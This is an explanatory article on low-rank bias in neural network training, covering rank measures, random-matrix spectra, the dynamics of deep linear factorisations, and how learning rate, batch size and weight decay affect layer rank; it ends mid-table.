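# Low-rank bias in gradient training, and how the learning rate shapes the singular values of learned weights

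## What does it mean for a trained weight matrix to be close to low rank?

Low-rank bias is the tendency of gradient-based training to produce neural networks whose weight matrices are close to matrices of low rank. Each layer of a network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of adjustable weights, then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training changes the weights gradually to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. In many trained networks, a few directions account for most of a weight matrix's strength, even when the loss contains no term that encourages this. Researchers care about the effect partly because a matrix close to low rank can be stored in less memory and multiplied with less computation, and partly because a bias toward simple matrices might explain why networks with more weights than training examples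 still predict well on new data. Training settings such as the learning rate can strengthen or weaken the effect, but its apparent strength also depends on how one measures rank.

The answer also depends on which matrix one measures. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four uses of "low-rank": for the weights, for the small correction matrices that some fine-tuning methods add to a finished model, for the gradients, and for the activations (the outputs of a layer). One of these can be low-rank when another is not. For example, adding a low-rank correction to a full-rank matrix generally leaves a full-rank matrix. Even for weights alone, one can measure the matrix of a single layer or the product of several layers' matrices, and the two can have quite different ranks.

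### Singular values and the spectrum

A weight matrix W with n rows and m columns turns a vector of m numbers into a vector of n numbers. Every W has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which consists of perpendicular unit input vectors v_1, v_2, ..., perpendicular unit output vectors u_1, u_2, ..., and stretching factors σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ... ≥ 0 such that W sends v_i to σ_i u_i. The factors are called singular values, and the full list of them is the spectrum. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to itself, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

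The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is one. Changing the last entry to 1.01 makes the singular values about 2.005 and 0.005. The rank is now two, but for most purposes the matrix still behaves like one of rank one.

Almost any small disturbance gives a low-rank matrix full rank, so exact rank reveals very little about trained networks. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning built partly on random matrices, treats full rank as normal for well-trained rectangular layers, meaning that all their singular values stay above zero. Exact and approximate rank also differ outside neural networks. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) examined 679 real networks, from brain wiring diagrams to social networks. The exact rank was often comparable to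 the size of the matrix, yet the singular values fell off quickly. "Close to low rank" refers to this spectral decay, meaning how fast the singular values drop from the largest to the smallest.

### Three measures that disagree

Three ways of turning a spectrum into a single number recur in the literature:

- Threshold rank: the number of singular values with σ_i > τσ_1, for a chosen fraction τ such as 0.01 or 0.05.
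- Stable rank: (σ_1² + σ_2² + ...) / σ_1².
- Effective rank: exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i / (σ_1 + σ_2 + ...).

Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced the effective rank in *The Effective Rank* because they wanted a version of rank that varies continuously, so that numerical methods could minimise it. They scaled the singular values to sum to one, treated them as probabilities, and took the exponential of the entropy. If only one singular value is nonzero, the entropy is zero and the effective rank is 1. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k.

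A 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 has a threshold rank of 100 at τ = 0.05, because every singular value is at least a tenth of the largest. At τ = 0.2 the threshold rank is 1, so this measure can depend heavily on the cutoff. The squares of the singular values sum to 100 + 99 = 199, and dividing by 10² gives a stable rank of 1.99. For the effective rank, the singular values sum to 109, so p_1 = 10/109 and the others are 1/109 each. The entropy is about 4.48, and its exponential gives an effective rank of about 88.

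So the same matrix has rank 100, 88 or 2, depending on the measure. Only the stable rank, which is 2, makes it low-rank. The table compares its spectrum with the spectra of three other 100 × 100 matrices, using a threshold of 5%.

| Singular values | Threshold rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One of 10, ninety-nine of 1 | 100 | 88 | 2.0 |
| σ_i = 1/i | 19 | 40 | 1.6 |
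| Ten of 1, ninety of 0.005 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The measures roughly agree when the spectrum is flat or has a cliff, and disagree when it has a spike or a slow slope. The stable rank in the second row is low because one singular value is much larger than the rest. Raising one singular value of the flat spectrum from 1 to 10 lowers the stable rank from 100 to about 2, although no direction has become weaker. A falling stable rank can mean that the top of the spectrum has grown, that the rest has shrunk, or both. A stable rank of 2 also does not guarantee a good rank-two approximation. Here, keeping only the two largest singular values would discard 98 of the 199 units of squared strength.

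Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, preferred the effective rank because one dominant singular value can hold the stable rank near one while many other directions remain active. Measures of rank also disagree in real models. GPT-2 small is a language model whose attention heads, the units that move information between words, each use matrices of rank at most 64. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that all of these matrices have rank 64 under a standard numerical tolerance, which is a threshold rank with a tiny τ. Their effective rank also averages close to 64, but it is noticeably lower for some heads, especially in the matrices that write a head's output.

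Thibeault and colleagues proved that the stable rank never exceeds the effective rank, which never exceeds the exact rank. The threshold rank can be higher or lower than the effective rank. For the spiked matrix in the table, the threshold rank is 100 and the effective rank is 88, while for the spectrum σ_i = 1/i they are 19 and 40.

Papers also use the same name for different definitions. Yan, Zhang and Tan (2025), in *ER-LoRA*, write both the stable rank and the effective rank with a free exponent on the singular values. The formulas above use exponent 2 for the stable rank and 1 for the effective rank. With exponent 2, the effective rank of the spiked matrix falls from 88 to about 20. Averages over a whole network also depend on how the matrices are weighted. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) weights each matrix by its number of parameters, while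 Andriianov and colleagues weight by the smaller side of the matrix and leave out the embedding and output layers. Effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if these details match.

A product of aligned layers has a steeper spectrum than the layers themselves. Suppose that two layers both have the spiked spectrum and that their singular directions line up, so that the strongest output direction of one is the strongest input direction of the next. Their product then has one singular value of 100 and ninety-nine of 1. Its effective rank is about 20, against 88 for each layer, and its stable rank is 1.01. A proof that the product is nearly low-rank therefore does not show that any single layer is.

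Multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant changes none of the three measures, because each formula divides by the largest singular value or by the sum of the singular values. W and 0.01W therefore have the same threshold, stable and effective rank, even though the scale sets how strongly the layer responds to its input.

### The spectrum before and after training

Training usually starts from random weights, and random matrices have a predictable spectrum. Let W be an n × m matrix, with m ≤ n, whose entries are independent and random with mean zero and standard deviation s. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, as the matrix grows, its singular values fill an interval with sharp ends at s√n(1 − √(m/n)) and s√n(1 + √(m/n)), and their histogram settles into a fixed shape. The ends depend on the size of the matrix and on s, not on whether the entries are Gaussian or uniform. Many papers plot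 squared singular values, so the ends are squared too. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025), for example, has them at (1 ± √γ)², with γ = m/n and suitably scaled entries.

The singular values of a random matrix are thus far from equal. In a 512 × 512 layer with the common Glorot initialisation, where s = 1/√512, they range from about 0 to 2. The law then gives a threshold rank of about 480 at τ = 0.05, an effective rank of about 412 and a stable rank of 128. An untrained square layer already has a stable rank of a quarter of its width, so finding that value after training is not evidence of low-rank bias. The fair comparison is with the same layer at initialisation.

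Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, studied a layer of this size. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units to classify small photographs into ten classes. At initialisation, the spectrum of the second hidden layer matched the law. After training, most singular values still lay in a bulk of nearly the same form, although the fit to this bulk had one more free parameter than the law. A few larger singular values had appeared above the bulk. The singular vectors of the bulk looked random under statistical tests, while those of the largest singular values did not.

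Balzano and colleagues subtracted the starting weights from the trained weights. In a linear network, a plain nonlinear network and two image models, the change in the second-to-last layer had only a few large singular values. The trained matrix in that layer is therefore a full-rank random matrix plus a nearly low-rank change.

Random matrix theory also predicts when such a change becomes visible. Thibeault and colleagues describe the simplest case, a low-rank signal plus independent Gaussian noise, scaled so that the singular values of the noise alone fill the interval from 0 to 2. A signal with singular value x produces an outlier above this bulk only if x is greater than 1, and the outlier appears at x + 1/x. A signal of 3 therefore appears at 3.33, whereas a signal of 0.8 produces no outlier. In a real network the learned change is not independent of the starting weights, so this result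 is a guide and not a theorem about training. It still explains why a spectrum without outliers does not prove that a layer learned nothing. Thamm and colleagues give an example in which a network learns to copy another network with random weights perfectly, but its spectrum contains no sign of what it learned.

A single outlier singular value changes the stable rank far more than the effective rank. Adding one singular value of 10 to the random 512 × 512 layer lowers the stable rank from 128 to about 6, but the effective rank only from 412 to about 401.

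Layers differ a good deal in how far they depart from the law, even within one model. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) shows two matrices from the same trained vision transformer, a type of image model. One has 99.73% of its spectrum inside the random bulk, while the other has 73% and fits the law badly. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found that the query matrices in three language models, which help decide which words an attention layer looks at, had larger outliers than the matrices that form the layer's output. They also followed the spectrum of one of these models, Pythia, through pretraining. A value matrix (which helps determine the content that attention passes on) in a block near the output grew strong outliers late in training, while one near the input grew fewer and smaller outliers.

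Outliers suggest a natural cutoff. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) treats singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur interval as noise and those outside it as signal, which replaces an arbitrary fraction τ with a threshold from theory. Staats and colleagues found that some matrices also depart from the law at the bottom of the spectrum, where the singular vectors line up with patterns in the layer's inputs, so counting only the values above the interval can miss small ones that carry signal.

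In some layers the upper edge of the bulk disappears. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, describe a smooth progression among trained matrices. Some matrices look purely random. In others, a few singular values fall just past the edge or well beyond it as spikes. The edge then blurs into a tail, which becomes heavy, with the number of large singular values falling off slowly, roughly as a power law. At the far end of the progression, the rank collapses. They fitted spectra along this range from one layer of a small image network, changing the batch size between training runs. The spectrum can be heavy-tailed even if the distribution of individual weights is not.

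Researchers disagree about whether these tails are power laws. Thamm and colleagues applied a more careful estimator to several image networks and found no power law in most of them, and Hodgkinson and colleagues themselves note that other distributions can look the same in practice. "Heavy tail" is safest as a description of slow decay that doesn't imply a particular exponent.

### The update rules

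An update rule changes the weights during training, taking the spectrum from its random start to its trained form. ℒ(W) is the loss and ∇ℒ(W) is its gradient, the matrix of derivatives with respect to each weight. In the rules below, ← means "becomes".

- Gradient descent: W ← W − η∇ℒ(W), where the loss covers the whole training set.
- Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD): W ← W − ηg, where g is the average gradient over B randomly chosen examples.
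- SGD with momentum: M ← βM + g, then W ← W − ηM, with β often 0.9.
- SGD with weight decay: W ← (1 − 2ηλ)W − ηg.
- Adam: M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)g and S ← β₂S + (1 − β₂)g², then W ← W − ηM/(√S + ε), with every operation entry by entry.

The learning rate η sets the length of each step, and the batch size B is the number of examples used for each gradient estimate. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate. Under a steady gradient g, the momentum M grows to g/(1 − β), so β = 0.9 makes each step ten times as long as it would be without momentum. Adam divides each entry of the update by the recent typical size of that entry's gradient. This gives all weights steps of similar size, so Adam's learning rate is not on the same scale as SGD's. Muon, a newer optimiser, instead rescales the singular values of the update matrix.

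Weight decay is the gradient step for a penalty λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights and also the sum of all squared singular values. The step multiplies every singular value by 1 − 2ηλ, or by 1 − ηλ in papers that put a half in front of the penalty. With Adam, most practitioners now use a decoupled form, AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly so that Adam's rescaling does not distort the decay. Because the shrinking scales all singular values equally, it does not change any of the three rank measures on its own, and any effect of weight decay on rank has to come from its combination with the gradient steps.

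Implicit bias is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty in the loss. For example, if we fit two weights so that w_1 + w_2 = 2, with squared error as the loss, the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always ends at (1, 1), because the gradient is the same for both weights and they move together. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews the general result that, in linear regression, training finds the perfect fit nearest to the starting point.

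Vardi also notes that theorists often prove such results for gradient flow, the continuous path dW/dt = −∇ℒ(W) that gradient descent follows as η shrinks to zero, because it is easier to analyse. A theorem about gradient flow has no learning rate, so it cannot by itself show what a larger one would do. In the two-weight example, gradient descent reaches the same point (1, 1) as gradient flow for every learning rate below one half. The learning rate can affect the solution once the model multiplies weight matrices together, because the gradient for each matrix then depends on the current values of the others.

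## Why does gradient descent learn large singular values before small ones?

When the gradient for each weight matrix depends on the other matrices, a direction in which those matrices have small singular values gets a small gradient, so it grows slowly until its singular values are larger. Directions with large target singular values get through this slow start first.

The simplest model with this behaviour is matrix factorisation, or a deep linear network. It multiplies L matrices with no nonlinearity between them, W = W_L ... W_2 W_1, and is trained to match a target matrix M. The product is a single matrix, so depth adds nothing to what the model can represent, but it does change the path that training takes.

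### The mode equation

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out this path for the loss ½‖W − M‖² under gradient flow, with no noise and no weight decay. This loss describes linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and M is then the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The derivation needs two assumptions about the starting weights:

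- Balanced layers: W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ for every pair of neighbouring layers. Neighbours then have the same singular values, and the output directions of one layer are the input directions of the next.
- Aligned singular directions: the product W has the same singular vectors as M.

Gradient flow preserves both properties, so the singular directions stay fixed and each mode (one singular direction of the product, with its singular value) evolves independently. If a mode has strength a in each of the L layers, its singular value in the product is σ = a^L, and it contributes ½(σ* − a^L)² to the loss, where σ* is the corresponding singular value of M.

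The derivative with respect to one layer's a, with the other L − 1 layers held fixed, gives da/dt = a^(L−1)(σ* − σ). All L layers change at once, so dσ/dt = L a^(L−1) da/dt = L a^(2L−2)(σ* − σ). Substituting a = σ^(1/L) gives the mode equation:

dσ/dt = L σ^(2−2/L) (σ* − σ)

The factor (σ* − σ) is the remaining error, which would also appear if one trained W directly. The factor σ^(2−2/L) comes from multiplying the layers, and it makes small singular values change slowly. For L = 1 it equals 1, so this slowdown disappears.

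### A worked example

With L = 2 the equation is dσ/dt = 2σ(σ* − σ). While σ is far below its target, it grows exponentially at rate 2σ*, so a mode with ten times the target has ten times the growth rate. The time to reach half the target is

t = (1/2σ*) ln((σ* − σ(0)) / σ(0)).

If σ(0) = 0.001, a mode with σ* = 1 reaches half its final value at t = ½ ln 999 ≈ 3.5, and a mode with σ* = 0.1 reaches half its final value at t = 5 ln 99 ≈ 23. One step of gradient descent with a small learning rate η advances t by about η, so at η = 0.01 these times are about 350 and 2,300 steps. A smaller η increases both step counts by the same factor, so the order stays the same. This argument doesn't cover learning rates too large for the approximation.

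At t = 10 the strong mode is essentially 1, while the weak one is about 0.007. If these are the only two modes, the product is closest to rank one partway through training. Its effective rank starts at 2, falls to about 1.04 at t = 10, and rises to about 1.36 once both modes reach their targets.

For L = 3, the strength a in each layer follows da/dt = a²(σ* − a³). Early in training, 1/a falls at a constant rate of σ*, starting from 10 when σ(0) = 0.001. The mode with σ* = 1 needs roughly 10 units of time to escape, and the mode with σ* = 0.1 needs roughly ten times as long. Exact integration gives 9.1 and 81 units.

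| Depth L | Time for σ* = 1 to reach half | Time for σ* = 0.1 to reach half | Weak mode when the strong one is at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 23 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 81 | 0.0013 |

With a single matrix, both modes reach half their targets at almost the same time, and the spectrum keeps its final shape throughout training. Adding a second layer separates these times, and a third layer widens the gap.

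The equation also describes directions that M does not contain, for which σ* = 0. With L = 2, the singular value of such a mode obeys dσ/dt = −2σ², so it takes 500 units of time to fall from 0.001 to 0.0005. In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) conclude that depth keeps the rank low under gradient descent mainly by delaying new modes, and much less by removing existing ones. They derive quite different equations for other optimisers, including Adam and Muon.

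### Why a small initialisation matters

With L = 2, if both modes start at 0.05 instead of 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its target at t ≈ 1.5 and the weak mode is at half its target from the beginning, so the product spends hardly any time near rank one. If both start at 10⁻⁶, the strong mode reaches half its target at t ≈ 6.9 and the weak mode at t ≈ 58, so the steps become long and distinct.

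Depth affects how small the starting values must be for gradient descent to learn the modes separately. Suppose two modes have targets 1 and 0.5 and both start at 10⁻⁶. When the strong mode reaches half its target, the weak one has grown to about 10⁻³ in a two-layer model but only about 8 × 10⁻⁶ in a three-layer model. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) derived the general rule in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. From a starting size α, the leftover second mode is of order α^(1−r) for two layers, where r is the ratio of the weaker target to the stronger, and a constant times α for three or more. Three layers can therefore produce a nearly rank-one matrix from a start of practical size, while two layers may need a far smaller one. Going beyond three layers helps little by this measure.

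A smaller starting size σ(0) delays each mode, with the wait growing logarithmically in 1/σ(0) for two layers and as a power of 1/σ(0) for more. In the example with targets 1 and 0.5, the strong mode takes 6.9 units of time with two layers and 99 with three.

Random weights satisfy neither assumption exactly, but training from a small initialization approximately satisfies both. Small random layers are nearly balanced because they are all close to zero. Alignment emerges because the loss is almost linear in W near zero. For the symmetric model W = UUᵀ, Li and colleagues show that U then follows U(t) = e^(tQ)U(0), where Q is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to W at zero. This is a continuous version of power iteration, which finds a matrix's strongest direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

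Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks from small random weights and found learning curves close to the formula. The curves were somewhat delayed because modes compete when they are not yet aligned.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, removed the alignment assumption. For balanced layers and any analytic loss ℓ, they proved that

dσ_i/dt = −L σ_i^(2−2/L) ⟨∇ℓ(W), u_i v_iᵀ⟩,

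where the bracket measures how fast the loss rises as mode i grows. The slowing factor is the same as before. It no longer depends on seeing every entry of M, which matters below.

### Each layer has a flatter spectrum than the product

A product of aligned layers has a steeper spectrum than the layers themselves. In a balanced network with L layers, each layer's singular values are exactly the L-th roots of the product's. In the two-layer example at t = 10, the product has singular values 1 and 0.007, while each layer has 1 and 0.083. Counting only singular values above 5% of the largest, the product has rank one and each layer has rank two.

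The difference is larger in a longer spectrum. Suppose a product has the spectrum σ_i = 1/i from the earlier table, which has a threshold rank of 19 and a stable rank of 1.6. Two balanced layers that multiply to it have singular values 1/√i, so each has a threshold rank of 100 and a stable rank of 5.2. With three layers, each has a stable rank of 11.5. Someone who measured only the layers would see little sign of low rank, and even less in a deeper model.

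### Missing entries and the nuclear-norm conjecture

When the loss covers every entry of M, networks of every depth converge to M. The learned matrix therefore has low rank only temporarily, and stopping early is the only way to keep it low. The final solution can reflect an implicit bias only when many solutions fit the data perfectly. The standard test is matrix completion, in which the loss covers only some entries of an unknown matrix and the goal is to predict the rest.

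Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, trained X = UUᵀ with U as large as X, so that X could have any rank. In one experiment, the true X was a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, and they supplied 300 random linear measurements, far fewer than its 1,275 free entries. Gradient descent on U, starting near zero with a small learning rate, recovered the true matrix well. Gradient descent on X itself also fitted the measurements but did not recover the true matrix.

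"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" (Gunasekar et al., 2017) proposed that the factorised model converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The conjecture was attractive because minimising the nuclear norm was already a standard way to recover low-rank matrices, with guarantees. The paper proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result.

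In the commuting case the eigenvectors of X stay fixed, so only its eigenvalues x_i = u_i² change. Suppose the data require only that x_1 + 2x_2 = 2. Gradient flow on x from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8), the fit with the smallest sum of squares. If gradient flow acts on u instead, and both x_i start at 10⁻⁶, the logarithm of x_2 rises twice as fast as that of x_1. By the time x_2 is close to 1, x_1 is only about 0.001. As the starting values shrink toward zero, the solution approaches (0, 1), the non-negative fit with the smallest sum, which here is the nuclear norm of X. The faster growth of strong directions in the mode equation thus leads to a small nuclear norm.

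The experiments mostly agreed with the conjecture. Gunasekar and colleagues tested an exhaustive grid of 3 × 3 matrix completion problems, and with small initializations most solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm. The largest deviations were within numerical error. On MovieLens, a set of about 100,000 film ratings, the smallest nuclear norm of any matrix that fitted the data was 8,391. Gradient descent on the factors reached 8,876, and gradient descent on the full matrix reached 20,912.

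The factorised solution also had a lower test error than the minimum-nuclear-norm one (0.263 against 0.288). Gunasekar and colleagues noted similar gaps in other experiments and acknowledged that these gaps might weaken the conjecture.

Arora and colleagues found in experiments that depth affects the solution, although they had also extended the proof for commuting measurements to every depth, which would suggest that it does not. They completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 with factorisations of two, three and four layers. With many observed entries, all depths matched both the true matrix and the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. With few observed entries, the factorisations recovered the matrix better than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution did, and had a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm. Three and four layers did better than two, and were indistinguishable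 from each other. A smaller initialisation changed the results for two layers but not for three, as the mode equation predicts.

Arora and colleagues suspected that no single norm could describe the outcome of gradient descent. The earlier agreement arose because, given enough observations, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one with the smallest rank.

### Counterexamples to norms

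*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a problem in which lowering the norm raises the effective rank. Take a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the missing entry. Its determinant is −1 whatever x is, so its two singular values multiply to 1. At x = 0 both are 1, and the nuclear norm is at its minimum and the effective rank at its maximum, both 2. At x = 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the nuclear norm is 10.2 and the effective rank is 1.06. The effective rank approaches 1 only as x goes to infinity.

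Gradient descent on W itself would leave W_11 at its starting value, since W_11 does not appear in the loss. In a factorisation of two or more layers, the factor σ^(2−2/L) prevents a singular value from reaching zero in finite time, so the determinant of the product cannot change sign. If the determinant starts positive, W_11W_22 must stay larger than W_12W_21. As the model fits the data, W_12W_21 approaches 1 and W_22 approaches 0, so W_11 has to grow without bound. Razin and Cohen proved that every norm of W goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the effective rank falls to its infimum of 1.

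The determinant starts positive with probability one half under common random initialisations, however small, and the theorem does not cover the other cases. The effect does not require the observed entry to be exactly zero. If the entry is 0.01, the same argument shows that x must be at least 100, and at x = 100 the matrix has rank one.

The solution in this example grows without bound, so the example does not strictly refute the conjecture, which concerns cases where training converges. Li and colleagues found a counterexample that does, using a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with six observed entries, which are 1, 100, 100 and their mirror images across the diagonal. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization converges to a rank-1 completion with entries as large as 10,000 and a nuclear norm of 20,002, even though a rank-2 completion has a nuclear norm of only 400.

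### Greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues described the low-rank bias with a procedure, greedy low-rank learning, instead of a norm. The procedure starts from the zero matrix and finds the direction in which adding a small rank-one piece reduces the loss fastest. It then trains a rank-one model until the loss stops falling. If the result is not yet the best fit, it adds a small piece in the new best direction and trains a rank-two model, and so on. They argue that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization follows the same path, lingering near the best solution of each rank it visits before escaping in the next direction.

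In experiments on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

They proved the equivalence fully for the first, rank-one phase. For later phases, the theorem assumes that training approaches each intermediate solution in a suitable way, which they expect to hold in general but did not prove. It also requires a single best direction at every stage. For three or more layers, the result covers the first phase from an initialization proportional to the identity matrix.

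Gradient descent can miss a low-rank solution when no single direction reduces the loss fastest. Suppose a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has no negative eigenvalues, both diagonal entries are observed to be 1, and the off-diagonal entry is missing. The all-ones matrix fits these entries and has rank one. But when the factorised model starts from a small multiple of the identity, both directions reduce the loss equally fast, so it stays diagonal and ends at the identity matrix, which has rank two. Every completion has a nuclear norm of 2, so the nuclear norm cannot distinguish them. Arora and colleagues used a larger example of this kind to rule out another family of rank-like measures, the Schatten quasi-norms, which sum the singular values raised to a power below one.

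The evidence favours the greedy account over any account in which gradient descent minimises a norm, but gradient descent does not find the lowest-rank solution in every problem. Nuclear norm minimisation still correctly describes gradient descent when the measurements commute and the conditions of the original proof hold.

### How much carries over to nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, which are nearly linear for small inputs. On a task with 32 input patterns and 1,000 outputs, the network learned the modes of the input–output correlation at roughly the predicted times. They expected the agreement to depend on the problem and the formula to fail once the units left their linear range.

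Razin and Cohen tested tensor factorisation, which extends matrix factorisation to arrays with more than two indices and corresponds to a certain type of nonlinear network. Gradient descent from small weights again tended to find solutions of low tensor rank. This rank describes the whole input–output function, as the rank of the product does in a linear network, rather than any one weight matrix.

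The results are less favourable to low-rank bias for ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z). Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, studied a network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices and two training examples. The inputs had length one and were between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and the two target vectors were linearly independent. To fit these targets, the second weight matrix must have rank 2, but the first could have rank 1, with its two rows pointing in opposite directions and each hidden unit responding to only one input.

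Gradient flow from small weights never finds this solution. If it reaches zero loss, the first matrix provably has rank 2. Once a unit responds to only one of the inputs, its weights can move only along that input. Since the two inputs are not opposite, the two rows do not end up opposite.

Under somewhat stricter conditions on the starting weights, with a probability of at least one eighth, the two rows end with comparable lengths and a substantial angle between them, so the matrix is not even approximately low-rank. In practice the failure appears more common than that bound. Timor and colleagues trained 288 such networks, and in all 79 that reached negligible loss, the weight matrices had stable ranks clearly above 1. Although this network is very small, it shows that the linear result does not extend to ReLU networks in general.

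The same paper contains positive results for deep ReLU networks whose total squared weight is as small as the data allow. Suppose that a network with k layers fits the data with non-negative outputs, and that each of its layers has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of at most b. Suppose also that at least one input has length at most 1 and a target of at least 1. Then in the smallest-weight network with K > k layers, the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm, averaged over layers, is at least (1/b)^(k/K). With k = 2, b = 10 and K = 20, the bound is 0.79, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 1.6 if all layers are alike. With K = 100, the stable rank falls to about 1.1.

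The proof compares the smallest-weight network with one that passes the output of the k layers through K − k further layers one unit wide. Those extra layers add little weight, so each layer of the smallest-weight network has a Frobenius norm at most slightly above 1. The largest singular values of its layers must average at least 1, or the output would be too small. This leaves little room in each layer for the other singular values. The result concerns the individual layers, unlike the results for linear networks.

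For two-class problems with the logistic loss, Timor and colleagues prove a similar bound for the network that separates the classes by the largest margin for its weight size. The bound approaches a stable rank of about 2 as depth grows. However, gradient flow is only known to approach a stationary point of that margin problem, which may not be the best one. With the squared loss, no theorem shows that gradient flow finds the smallest weights. Practitioners usually add weight decay to favor small weights.

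## How do mini-batches and weight decay together lower the rank of each layer?

Weight decay alone shrinks all of a layer's singular values by the same factor. But it also steadily shrinks the contribution of old updates, and each new update computed from a few examples has low rank. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) combines these two facts into an upper bound on the rank of each layer. The bound applies to ordinary nonlinear networks of any width and depth and requires no assumptions about the data or the initial weights.

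### Old updates fade and recent ones have low rank

A fully connected layer turns its input u into z = Wu. For one training example, let δ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to z. The gradient with respect to W is then δuᵀ. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of uᵀ, so its rank is at most 1. The gradient of a mini-batch of B examples is the average of B such matrices, so its rank is at most B. A convolutional layer applies one small matrix to many patches of an image, and each patch adds its own δuᵀ, so the rank of one example's gradient can be as high as the number of patches, m.

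SGD with weight decay computes W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)W_{T−1} − ηg_{T−1}, where g is the mini-batch gradient. Substituting the same rule for W_{T−1}, then for W_{T−2}, and so on for n steps gives

W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)^n W_{T−n} − η Σ_{j=1..n} (1 − 2ηλ)^(j−1) g_{T−j}.

The sum contains n gradients of rank at most B, so its rank is at most Bn. The other term may have full rank, but it shrinks exponentially as n grows. W_T therefore lies within (1 − 2ηλ)^n ‖W_{T−n}‖ of a matrix of rank at most Bn.

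To turn this into a relative error, one has to know that the weights were not much larger n steps ago than they are now. Galanti and colleagues assume that the ratio of the norms at consecutive steps tends to 1. Late enough in training, W_{T−n} is then at most twice as large as W_T, and n = ln(2/ε)/(2ηλ) steps bring the relative error down to ε. The result is that W_T is within relative error ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

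B ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ),

or m times this for a convolutional layer. It holds for any matrix norm. If the norm is the largest singular value, the bound limits the threshold rank: no more than this many singular values exceed εσ_1. At λ = 0 the starting weights never fade, and the argument gives no bound at all.

### The bound in numbers

Galanti and colleagues tried the bound on a network with two hidden layers of 10,000 units, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With B = 6, η = 0.1, λ = 0.008 and ε = 0.3, the bound is 6 × 1.90 / 0.0016 ≈ 7,100, which is below the width of 10,000 but still weak. The first layer's rank cannot exceed 3,072, the number of inputs per image, so the bound restricts only the 10,000 × 10,000 matrix between the hidden layers. Even an untrained random matrix of that size satisfies it, because by the Marchenko–Pastur law only about 6,200 of its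 singular values exceed 30% of the largest.

With more common settings, such as B = 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3.8 million, far above the rank of any layer in use.

The bound is this loose because it counts every gradient as a new direction. In the second example, the network trains on each of the 50,000 images about 77 times over n ≈ 30,000 steps. If an image produces a similar δuᵀ each time, or if the inputs to the layer lie close to a few directions, the sum has a much lower rank than Bn.

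This upper bound is so far above the true rank that it cannot establish how the true rank responds to the training settings. It does suggest that rank should fall with a larger learning rate, stronger weight decay or smaller batches, and that without weight decay the learning rate and batch size should have little effect.

### Sweeps on image classifiers

To test the prediction, Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the data). They used SGD without momentum and cut the learning rate tenfold after 60, 100 and 200 epochs. After each epoch they divided every weight matrix by its norm, counted the singular values above 0.001, and averaged the counts over the layers. They repeated the experiment with other networks and data sets.

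| Network and data | Setting varied | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | η | λ = 0.0005 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | λ | η = 1.5 |
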